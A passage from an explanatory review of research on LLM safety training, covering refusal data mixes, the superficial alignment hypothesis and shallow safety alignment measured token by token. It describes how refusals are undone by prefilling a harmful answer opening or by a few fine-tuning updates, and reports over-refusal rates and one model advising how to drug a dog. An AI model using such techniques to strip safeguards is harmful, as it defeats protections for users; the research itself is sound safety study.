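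The best mix varies between models. Zbib and colleagues looked for mixes that made models refuse about 90% or more of harmful prompts with as few wrong refusals as possible. For four of their five models, the best mix they tried was only 5% refusals. The fifth, Fanar, refused 79% of harmful prompts with that mix and needed 20% refusals. All five had already been trained as assistants and refused 70% to 86% of harmful prompts at the start. The Brazilian model refused almost none before its safety training, which may be why refusals had to make up around half of its mix.

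Meta reported in 2024 that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 needed a larger share of safety data in its training mix than the 70-billion-parameter version to be comparably safe. The larger model was also better at telling harmful requests from borderline ones. Meta ran these tests internally, on models that are now old. If the pattern still holds, a mix tuned on a small model will make a large one refuse more than it needs to.

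### Knowing the facts and reading the intention

Safety examples also differ in what makes the request harmful. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts them into three types. "Explicit" examples contain risky content, such as a slur or a politically prohibited term, but no ill intent. "Implicit" examples, such as sarcasm meant to wound, have ill intent but no risky content. "Mixed" examples have both.

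One series of DPO runs used 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 implicit examples and, at each of those sizes, varied the number of explicit ones from zero to 100,000. At first, adding explicit examples made the model safer on both kinds of test request. After that, adding more kept improving its answers to explicit requests but barely improved its answers to implicit ones. Adding implicit examples beyond 3,000 didn't help much either.

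Tan and colleagues think this is because a model can learn to notice bad intentions from a few thousand examples but needs knowledge to recognise dangerous content. They give the example of acetaminophen, an ordinary painkiller, and acetomorphine, which is heroin. A model can't tell the two apart just by being generally cautious. When they let a trained model look up information and review its own answer, its safety score on explicit requests rose from 72.9% to 90.1% without any more safety training, which fits their explanation.

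They conclude that 10,000 explicit and 3,000 implicit examples can be as effective as about 60,000 unsorted ones. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because their main comparison added 1,000 mixed examples, for a total of 14,000, and used a modified form of DPO, so the results can't be attributed to the choice of examples alone. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the smaller set did slightly worse than 60,000 ordinary examples on two tests built from public data, with 98.2% safe answers against 99.3% on one and 93.5% against 95.2% on the other. It did much better, 90.2% against 77.6%, on Alibaba's own unreleased test of 10,000 hard cases from its search app.

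The harm from the larger set is clearer. Llama's average score on general-ability tests fell from 67.3% to 59.8% after training with 60,000 safety examples. It barely changed with 20,000 ordinary safety examples or with the 14,000 chosen ones. Each mix also included about 260,000 general examples, so safety data made up about 19% of the largest mix and 5% of the smallest.

### Choosing examples by what they cover

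Sorting requests into three types is coarse. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many thousands of features. Many of these match a recognisable idea, such as biological weapons or copyright. They counted a feature as safety-related if it was active in a larger share of safety prompts than of ordinary prompts. Then they picked prompts one at a time, always taking the one with the highest value of

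newly covered safety features ÷ words in the prompt

Dividing by prompt length keeps long prompts from ranking high just because they mention more things. A 17-word question about getting away with corporate fraud ranked eighth, while a 212-word request that kept returning to one theme, justifying violent protest, ranked 18,773rd.

To test the method, Li and colleagues used it to choose 1,200 examples from a public set called TRIDENT-Core, drew another 1,200 at random, and trained the same model on each set. Averaged over six safety tests, the model gave unsafe answers 8.9% of the time with the chosen examples and 13.1% with the random ones. Both sets had the same size and source, so this is good evidence that the range of harms covered matters. But Li and colleagues reported only unsafe answers for this comparison, so the chosen examples might have caused more over-refusal.

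The finished set has 2,400 examples. Half are a selection from TRIDENT-Edge, a related set that includes jailbreaks. For the other half, one model rewrote harmless prompts until a safety classifier flagged them but another model still judged them harmless. The model being trained learned to answer these prompts. The table compares this set with others on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained to follow instructions but had no safety training.

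| Training set | Examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Harmful requests only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Harmless look-alikes only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.0% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |

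The last four rows are two small experiments on the effect of adding more data. TRIDENT-Edge has no harmless look-alikes, and using eight times as much of it changed very little. WildJailbreak has both harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, and using about a hundred times as much of it improved the model on both measures. More data seems to have helped most when it included both kinds of request. The pattern was weaker on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, where the full WildJailbreak set reduced over-refusal but left unsafe answers at about 10%.

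Li and colleagues rank their 2,400 examples above all the larger sets, using a score that combines unsafe answers and wrong refusals. The small set ranks first because it causes fewer wrong refusals; TRIDENT does best on unsafe answers alone. The small set's lead over WildJailbreak also depends partly on the choice of tests. One of the five over-refusal tests, FalseReject, comes from the project whose method inspired how Li and colleagues wrote the harmless half of their examples. With that test excluded, Llama refuses 32.0% of harmless prompts after training on the small set and 23.5% after training on all of WildJailbreak. Qwen3.5-9B still refuses fewer after training on the small set, 17.6% against 21.5%.

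### Reasoning in the model's own words

For a reasoning model, a safety example can include the reasoning as well as the answer. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had each model write its own examples. In a note before each harmful request, they told the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They kept the responses that a safety classifier accepted, removed the note, and trained the model on those responses. For harmless requests, they trained the model on its ordinary answers.

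They compared this with SafePath, a method that teaches the model to begin its reasoning about a harmful request with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the response untrained. SafePath normally uses only 400 examples, so they also ran it on the same prompts as their own method. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, with harmful answers averaged over three tests.

| Safety training | Harmful answers | Harmless look-alikes refused |
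|---|---|---|
| None added | 26.0% | 0.4% |
| Fixed phrase, 400 examples | 27.1% | 1.2% |
| Fixed phrase, full set of prompts | 14.7% | 2.0% |
| Reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, 40,000 examples | 38.9% | 1.2% |
| The model's own reasoning, full set of prompts | 5.6% | 1.2% |

The number of examples clearly mattered for the fixed phrase. Training on it had no effect with 400 examples but nearly halved harmful answers with the full set. Training on the model's own reasoning for the same prompts left fewer than half as many harmful answers as the phrase did. Part of that gain could come from the extra text, because the phrase is only five words per harmful request and a full chain of reasoning is much longer.

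SafeChain is a set of 40,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model than Qwen3-8B. Training Qwen3-8B on SafeChain made it less safe than it was before. On StrongReject, one of the three tests, harmful answers rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. When Lee and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-8B on its own responses to prompts from SafeChain, harmful answers fell to 0.3%. The source of the responses mattered far more here than the number of examples.

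Self-written data still has to include requests that the model handles poorly. In another run, Lee and colleagues left out the note, sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe, which favours requests the model already handles well. Training on these made Qwen3-8B slightly worse, raising its combined average for harmful answers and over-refusal from 19.6% to 21.3%. The method also needs a model that can recognise harm when someone points it out, so it may not work on a base model without safety training.

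### Whether reasons carry over to unfamiliar requests

Refusals learned in one setting can transfer poorly to another. Zbib and colleagues trained their five models on mixes that included harmful requests in standard Arabic, and the models then refused 90% to 93% of harmful prompts in standard Arabic. When the harmful prompts were in Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters, three of the five models refused fewer than 55%, and the training had raised refusals by only 5 to 13 percentage points. The models may have failed to recognise some of the harmful requests because they couldn't read Arabizi well.

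A model that has learned why something is harmful might recognise the harm in a form it has never seen. Some developers have long used written principles partly for this reason. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a short list of principles, and the resulting assistant tends to explain its objections instead of refusing evasively. To test whether the reasons themselves help, an experiment has to compare models trained on refusals that give reasons with models trained on plain refusals of the same requests, using test requests unlike those in training.

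Kim and Kim trained their models only on direct harmful requests, but tested them on four sets of harmful requests that included disguised ones and jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 25% of the test requests on average after training on 256 bare refusals, and with 20% after training on 256 reasons. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 27% and 15%. Adding a refusal to the reason changed neither model's result by more than one percentage point. Training on reasons therefore carried over somewhat better than training on refusals. However, the reasons were also longer, which may explain their advantage on disguised requests, since Kim and Kim checked the effect of length only on direct ones.

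Lee and colleagues tested two sets of the same size, DirectRefusal and STAR-1, that allow a rougher comparison for reasoning models. STAR-1's examples contain reasoning based on policies, while DirectRefusal attaches one fixed line of reasoning to every refusal, and the requests in the two sets also differ. Reasoning from policies brought no extra safety on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, where Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers 28% of the time after DirectRefusal and 29% after STAR-1. But over-refusal was much lower after STAR-1, at 6.8% against 37.6%. On an 8-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, STAR-1 led to less over-refusal and also to fewer harmful answers (18% against 33%).

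Lee and colleagues also removed the reasoning from their own refusal examples and left everything else, including the requests, unchanged. On the same distilled model, the combined average of harmful answers and over-refusal rose from 19.1% to 33.7%. On the smallest model they tried, Qwen3-0.6B, it fell slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%. That model is generally weak at reasoning, and its own explanations may not have been good enough to learn much from.

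## The superficial alignment hypothesis

Ten safety examples were nearly enough to make one reasoning model refuse harmful requests, which Xie and colleagues attribute to knowledge the model already had. The superficial alignment hypothesis (SAH) extends that explanation to alignment as a whole. The hypothesis has decent support for some kinds of behaviour. Researchers often mention it alongside the fragility of safety training, but it doesn't imply that fragility without a further premise.

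### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a question in the style of an encyclopaedia, a forum quarrel or a school essay. On this view, alignment selects the style of a helpful assistant. Selecting a style should take much less data than learning a subject, so a small set of examples should be enough.

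To test this, they trained a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, wrote 200 themselves, and took the other 50 from a collection of language tasks. They used a wide variety of requests but kept the answers in one style.

Human raters then compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and equal to or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. Raters also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

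Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise the helpfulness ratings ChatGPT gave its answers, although more varied prompts and better answers in the training data did. A few examples of a new kind had a large effect. When 30 dialogues were added to the 1,000 single exchanges, the share of excellent replies in conversation rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

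These results are good evidence that a strong base model needs little data to behave like an assistant. They are weaker evidence about where its knowledge came from, because the comparison measured which answers people preferred, not what the model knew before and after training.

### Thirteen safety examples

Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of LIMA's training examples, 13 of which contained a toxic or malicious request. The responses to those requests partly or fully declined and explained why. The 13 examples were 1.3% of the training set and far fewer than the 100 at which Bianchi and colleagues first saw harm scores fall.

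The test set contained 30 sensitive prompts, and LIMA responded safely to 80% of them. It handled six of the ten prompts with malicious intent safely, so it also handled 18 of the other 20 safely. It refused to give out a celebrity's address. But when a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food that would "look natural", the model recommended a drug and explained how to dose it. Zhou and colleagues reported that LIMA was more likely to respond unsafely when the malice was implicit, but they gave no separate rates for open and implicit requests.

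Six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. No version of the model was trained without the 13 examples, so we can't tell from the test what they contributed. Later results suggest they contributed little. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, used LIMA's method on four smaller base models and tested them on direct harmful requests. The rate of harmful answers rose from 66% to 84% for Llama-2-7B and from 80% to 82% for Llama-2-13B. It fell from 92% to 68% for a Mistral model and from 29% to 17% for a small Qwen model. Learning to answer like an assistant may make a model more likely to answer any request, including harmful ones.

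The experiment behind the hypothesis is therefore poor evidence that a handful of examples can make a model safe. The dose-response experiments with a few hundred safety examples are better evidence.

### Few changed weights, or none

Experiments that limit something other than the number of examples also support the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) groups the support into three arguments: a model can adapt to a new task with few examples, with few changed weights, or with a prompt alone.

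The argument from weights relies on methods such as LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small add-ons with less than 1% as many weights. Other researchers have compressed the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per weight with little loss of performance, and they take this as a sign that fine-tuning adds little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that one bit per weight is still far too high an estimate. For a model with 3 billion weights it comes to 3 billion bits, while the largest fine-tuning dataset in their own experiments takes up about 30 million. Anyone with the base model, the dataset and the training recipe can reproduce the fine-tuned weights, so the size of the dataset gives a much tighter limit on what training added.

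In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used prompting to argue for the hypothesis. They first compared base models with their tuned versions token by token. The tuned model wrote an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. On average over 1,000 prompts, Llama-2's base version ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the tokens it ranked lower concerned style, such as "Thank" and "However", or safety, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The two models also differed less later in an answer.

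The small share of changed tokens doesn't mean that training made little difference to safety, because one changed token in a hundred can reverse the outcome. The base model was continuing text that the tuned model had written. Once an answer begins with "I cannot", a base model will probably go on to decline, so only a token or two will differ. The same base model might have complied if it had written the first word itself. The averages also mostly describe ordinary answers, since only 200 of the 1,000 prompts were harmful.

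Lin and colleagues then tried to make base models act as assistants without further training. Their method, URIAL, puts a general description of a responsible assistant and a few example answers before every request. ChatGPT rated the safety of the answers to 200 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5.

| Model | Method | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | Simple template | 1.57 |
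| Llama-2-7B, base | Ordinary examples in the prompt | 1.97 |
| Llama-2-7B, base | URIAL, 3 examples | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7B, base | URIAL, 8 examples | 4.97 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat | Safety training | 5.00 |
| Llama-2-70B, base | Simple template | 1.50 |
| Llama-2-70B, base | URIAL, 1 example | 4.88 |

The three-example prompt includes a reply to someone who wants to torture a friend for stealing money. The reply sympathises, objects and suggests alternatives. The one-example prompt's only example is about renewable energy, yet the 70-billion-weight model still scored 4.88 with it, so much of that score must have come from the description of a responsible assistant. This is strong evidence that a base model can already tell many harmful requests from harmless ones and write a refusal. The evidence on over-refusal is weaker, because Lin and colleagues gave individual cases in which URIAL answered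 a harmless question that a chat model refused, but did not measure a rate.

### What more data still improves

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that LIMA and URIAL were mostly tested on chat, where style counts for a lot. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps of reasoning, using from 100 to 10,000 examples where the datasets were large enough. They scored answers for correctness, and accuracy kept rising roughly as a power law:

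P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The law held over the range tested, but it has to fail eventually because accuracy can't go above 100%.

They also used GPT-4o to label wrong answers as failures of format, reasoning or arithmetic. Format errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets.

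Their most useful comparison was between two versions of the same base model, Llama-3-8B, one trained on 1,000 examples from LIMA and the other on 1,000 mathematics examples. On a mathematics test, the LIMA version had 14.7% accuracy and the mathematics version 46.5%. When GPT-4o chose between their answers without scoring them for correctness, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. Using a judge that rewards style can hide a large difference in ability, which may partly explain why helpfulness ratings stayed level in LIMA's own data-scaling experiment.

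Refusal tests can mislead in a similar way. A model can learn the format of an apology from very few examples, but deciding which requests to refuse takes judgement, which a test made up only of harmful requests barely measures. Apologies may also mislead the judges. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that adding an apology to an unsafe prompt can lead a safety judge to label it harmless.

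Raghavendra and colleagues also questioned the claim that knowledge comes only from pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and used them to fine-tune both the base model and a version already trained in multi-step reasoning on older facts. The version with reasoning training then correctly answered 55% of questions that required reasoning from a new event, compared with 37% for the base version. Fine-tuning had evidently added facts, and the earlier reasoning training had made them more usable.

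The results above come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone. A similar pattern seems to hold when reinforcement learning follows SFT, at least in a small model. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports that, in a model with a billion weights, a minimal amount of SFT taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

It is harder to say whether the improved reasoning is new. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a model that matched an early OpenAI reasoning model after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and argues that the ability must already have been in the pretrained weights. If so, later training cannot bring out an ability that pretraining never supplied. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) allows that good enough demonstrations may give a model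 behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify behaviour it already had.

Safety training probably involves some of each. Any base model can produce the sentence "I can't help with that", so training only has to make it more likely when a refusal is appropriate. But recognising a dangerous request can require knowledge the model lacks, as in the acetomorphine example.

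### How much of alignment is style

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the superficial share of alignment directly. In a language model, many layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final output layer converts that list into a score for every possible next token. They froze everything in the base model except the output layer, then trained that layer to match the chat model's next-token probabilities as closely as possible, as measured by KL divergence. This training could change which words the model produced but not how it processed the request. They called whatever the model gained superficial knowledge.

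| Version of Llama-2-7B | Harmful answers | Mathematics problems solved | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base with URIAL prompt | 7% | 4.9% | 41% |
| Base with new output layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

On average across the 7- and 13-billion-weight models, the new output layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. It recovered all of the gain in safety at both sizes. Careful processing was part of what it failed to recover. In one problem, the modified model laid out the steps as neatly as the chat model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

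Chen and colleagues conclude that superficial knowledge makes up a large part of alignment but not all of it, and that safety is the most superficial part they tested. But the safety result rests on a narrow test. They trained the new layer on 421 harmful questions and tested it on 100 more from the same collection, all of them direct requests. They didn't include disguised requests or measure over-refusal, which would have tested the model's judgement.

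Chen and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning destroys this superficial part. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a dataset that gives the model a new identity, which Qi, Zeng and colleagues had found to be especially damaging although it contains no harmful requests. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 96%. Chen and colleagues had already stored the superficial knowledge in a separate module, which adjusts the token scores a model has computed. Attaching this module reduced harmful answers to 8%, with little change in general knowledge, while URIAL's prompt reduced them only to 93%. Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca did less damage, raising harmful answers to 20%, and the module cut that to 5%.

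The fine-tuned model had evidently kept enough information about the requests for a simple correction to restore its refusals. The module lasted because it sat outside the weights that fine-tuning changed, so this doesn't show that superficial knowledge lasts inside a model.

### Safety as a choice between two responses

In 2024, Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim proposed a version of the hypothesis for safety, called the superficial safety alignment hypothesis. They treat safety alignment as a special case of binary classification, in which the model either fulfils a request or refuses it. On this view, a model that can fulfil harmful requests needs to learn to choose correctly between the two and to have a standard refusal to give, but it doesn't need new knowledge of the world. According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the hypothesis attributes safety gains to small reorientations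 in the directions that decide a model's response.

This version fits the evidence on plain harmful requests better than LIMA's wording does, because a refusal differs from a recipe for a poison in substance as well as format.

It also makes the task easy to underestimate. The choice has two outcomes, but the boundary between them can be complex because requests vary so much. Whether to explain how a lock works depends on who is asking, which door they mean, and what they said earlier. A few examples can teach a model that it can refuse and roughly when it should. In the dose-response results on jailbreaks, safety kept improving into the tens of thousands of preference pairs, which suggests that the finer parts of the boundary take far more than a few examples to learn.

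Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, attribute superficial safety to the common assumption that a model will implicitly learn to judge safety while it learns to refuse. They propose giving the model an explicit safety signal instead. If they are right, superficiality is a fault of current training methods, not a permanent property of alignment.

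### Measuring a task in bits

Much of the argument so far turns on words that LIMA left undefined, such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced them with a quantity. A task T consists of a range of inputs and a way to score the outputs. Its complexity at performance d is the length of the shortest program that scores at least d. If the program may also use a model M, the definition becomes

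C(T at d, given M) = length of the shortest program that, using M, scores at least d on T

The program's length doesn't include the pretrained model's weights. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, a short program can reach a high score with a pretrained model but not without one.

Nobody can compute the shortest program, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on the length of the shortest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote three kinds of program, one for each argument in favour of the hypothesis. The first kind contained compressed examples and trained the model on them, the second contained the weights of an add-on, and the third contained a compressed prompt. This let them compare all three arguments by program length. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples in the middle range, and add-on weights among the longest.

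The programs were short. The three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of an ordinary image, raised it to 78.4%. Pretraining, by comparison, uses terabytes of text.

They also compared stages of training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B never got above 1.1% on the mathematics problems, whatever program they tried. After pretraining it could reach 67.6%, but that took a program of about 600 kilobytes. A smaller model, SmolLM3, needed a 6.2-gigabyte program to reach its best score after pretraining. Once the models had gone through their developers' full post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved their scores. Pretraining had made good performance possible, and post-training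 had greatly shortened the program needed to reach it. Part of the drop in program length may be because both models' post-training data included the training sets for these tests.

The definition answers Raghavendra and colleagues by including a target score. A short program may take a model to 78%, while reaching 95% may take far more data, and the hypothesis is compatible with both. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to count only changes to the output layer as superficial, as Chen and colleagues did. On mathematics, training that layer gave programs that were neither short nor accurate. The definition's flexibility makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no maximum length for a short program and no minimum for a high score. They study the trade-off between length and score instead.

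Their main tasks were mathematics, translation from English to French and instruction following, so applying the results to refusal is an inference. If the score is just the share of harmful requests refused, a one-line program that always prints "I can't help with that" gets 100% without any model. The hypothesis concerns tasks that are hard without a model, so it would not apply to refusal scored this way. A sensible score would also penalise refusing harmless requests. URIAL's one-example prompt is 543 tokens long, which suggests that a short program can get a base model quite far on such a test, though how far it can get on the hard cases is unknown.

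### From few examples to fragile safety

Even if a few examples are enough to make a model safe, it doesn't follow that the safety is superficial and that a little more training will remove it. That may well be true of many models, though. Ten harmful examples were enough to undo much of Llama-2's safety training.

In terms of task complexity, "few examples suffice" means that a short program can make a base model produce refusals, and "safety is fragile" means that a short program can make a safety-trained model produce harmful answers. These are different tasks on different models, and a change that is easy to make is not necessarily easy to reverse.

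A simple invented model shows what is missing. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is a single number s, and the model refuses harmful requests as long as s is above 1. Later training lowers s by r with each update. Then

updates until refusal fails = (s − 1) ÷ r

Suppose one pass over ten safety examples raises s from 0 to 1.2, and further passes over the same ten raise it to 3. Both versions refuse everything on the first test. If r is 0.02, refusal fails after 10 updates in the first version and after 100 in the second, although both learned from the same examples. If the later training doesn't affect s, refusal never fails. A set of 10,000 examples could also leave s at 1.2. The number of examples isn't in the formula, so it matters only if it changes s or r.

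The argument for fragility therefore holds only if safety training leaves a narrow margin, later training pushes hard in the opposite direction, or both.

The margin may be narrow because supervised fine-tuning changes the weights less as the model assigns a higher probability to the desired response. Once a model refuses nearly every request in its safety set, it learns little more from that set, and further examples of the same kind may add little. The margin could also be narrow because refusal depends on very little of the model's output. Qi, Panda and colleagues connect the superficial alignment hypothesis with their finding that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Other researchers look for the weakness in a small number of directions in the weights.

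The theory of elasticity, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains it, holds that each dataset a model has trained on pulls the model back with a force proportional to the dataset's size and to the change in the model's distance from that data, measured by KL divergence. Pretraining data vastly outweighs safety data, so further training tends to move the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, for example, are about two million times as many as 10,000 safety examples of 300 tokens each would contain, and about 200,000 times as many as 100,000 such examples would. If the theory is right, safety training would be fragile even with a large dataset, and that fragility would have little to do with how few examples were enough to make the model safe initially.

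The hypothesis does support the weaker conclusion that harmful knowledge can be recovered from a safety-trained model. If alignment leaves the knowledge from pretraining in place, the model still has whatever harmful knowledge the base model had, and someone only has to remove the refusals to get it. How much training that takes remains an open question.

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the hypothesis should have prompted more scrutiny of safety methods, but instead encouraged the belief that alignment takes few resources and may no longer need human feedback. A developer who believes this may stop collecting safety data as soon as the first test looks good, even though s could be 1.2 or 3.

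The competing premises predict different results, so experiments can distinguish them. If the margin determines how long refusals last, extra passes over a small safety set should sometimes make them last longer, even with no new examples. If refusals are fragile because the examples are too alike, only more varied examples should help. If elasticity dominates, neither should help much with a safety set of any size practical for developers.

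## How many tokens deep a refusal goes

A model's refusals may be fragile because they depend so much on how the response begins. In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues measured how far into a response the effect of safety training reaches, and based their account of shallow safety alignment on that measurement. Depth here means position in the response, not layers in the network. They call a model deeply aligned if it could start a harmful answer and still refuse to continue.

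### Measuring depth one token at a time

The measurement needs a base model and the safety-trained version of it. Both receive the same harmful request and the same unfinished harmful answer, and each gives a probability for every possible next token. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are at that position:

KL = Σ P_aligned(v) × ln(P_aligned(v) ÷ P_base(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models predict the same probabilities, and large when the aligned model gives high probability to tokens that the base model rarely produces. Repeating the calculation at each position shows where safety training changed the model's predictions.

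In this invented example, someone asks how to get into a neighbour's house while she is away, and the harmful answer starts "First, find an open". The table groups all the other tokens at each position into a single alternative to keep the arithmetic short.

| Position | Token in the harmful answer | Base model's probability | Aligned model's probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 40% | 1% | 0.46 |
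| 2 | , | 80% | 60% | 0.10 |
| 3 | find | 40% | 30% | 0.02 |
| 4 | an | 50% | 48% | 0.001 |
| 5 | open | 70% | 70% | 0 |

At the first position, the calculation is 0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.40) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 ÷ 0.60) = 0.46, which is 78% of the total. The aligned model would write all five tokens in 0.06% of its responses and the base model in 4.5%, so safety training has made this opening about 74 times less likely. Nearly all of that protection is in the first word, "First". If something else supplies it, the aligned model writes the other four tokens 6% of the time and the base model 11%.

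To measure the divergence, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answer their 330 harmful requests. They used these answers to compare Llama-2-7B with its chat version, and Google's Gemma-7B with its instruction-tuned version. For both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. This pattern is not peculiar to safety training, because Lin and colleagues had also found, in a token-by-token comparison on mostly ordinary prompts, that tuned and base models differ less as an answer goes on.

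### What the opening decides

The chat version of Llama-2-7B began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the tuned Gemma model began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable". To test the effect of such phrases alone, Qi and colleagues put them at the start of responses for the two base models, which had no safety training, and let the models continue.

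| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The safety-trained Gemma model gave harmful answers to 2.1% of the requests without being given an opening. Its base model looked just as safe when its answers were started with a five-word refusal. Base models learn from pretraining that text that starts with a refusal usually continues refusing. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect on this test by making the model more likely to start with a refusal.

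The test contained only harmful requests, but *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Llama-3.1-8B that included harmless prompts. When every response began with a fixed refusal opening, a judge counted 99.0% of the responses to one set of harmful requests as safe. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.0% to 29.0% on one set and from 11.0% to 23.7% on another. Unlike a safety-trained model, which has to determine when to produce a refusal opening, this method adds one to every response.

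Qi and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving the safety-trained Llama-2 model the beginning of a harmful answer. With five tokens supplied, it gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the requests. The rate was 51.5% with 10 tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came with the first five tokens, and the rate had nearly levelled off by 20. The base model's rate was 68.6% when given only the requests, so with 40 tokens supplied the safety-trained model had lost most of its advantage, but perhaps not all of it.

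### The first tokens under later training

Fine-tuning can change those same few tokens quickly. Training on harmful examples raised Llama-2's attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Qi and colleagues also measured the training loss, the size of the gradient and the change in the model's predictions at each token position, and all three were largest at the first few tokens.

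This follows from how the loss works. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the burglary example, the aligned model gives "First" a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6, and "open" a probability of 70%, for a loss of 0.36. Safety training has made the harmful opening improbable, so harmful fine-tuning initially pushes hardest there.

Harmless data also produced large early gradients. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on summaries of chat conversations and, separately, on database queries. After ten updates, the ASR was 22.1% with the summaries and 13.6% with the queries. After more than 600, it was 25.5% and 14.9%, so nearly all the loss of safety happened in the first ten.

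Qi and colleagues' hypothesis concerns how chat models open ordinary answers. Llama-2 had learned to start with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in the new data began directly with the summary or the query. This mismatch causes large updates at the first token positions, which may disturb refusals because they start there too. There are competing explanations based on the model's weights.

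### Why more refusals may not go deeper

In an ordinary safety example for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the response refuses from its first word. Nobody would naturally write one that gives two steps of a burglary and then declines. So a set of 100,000 ordinary examples, like a set of 100, may not include any response that starts a harmful answer and then refuses to continue.

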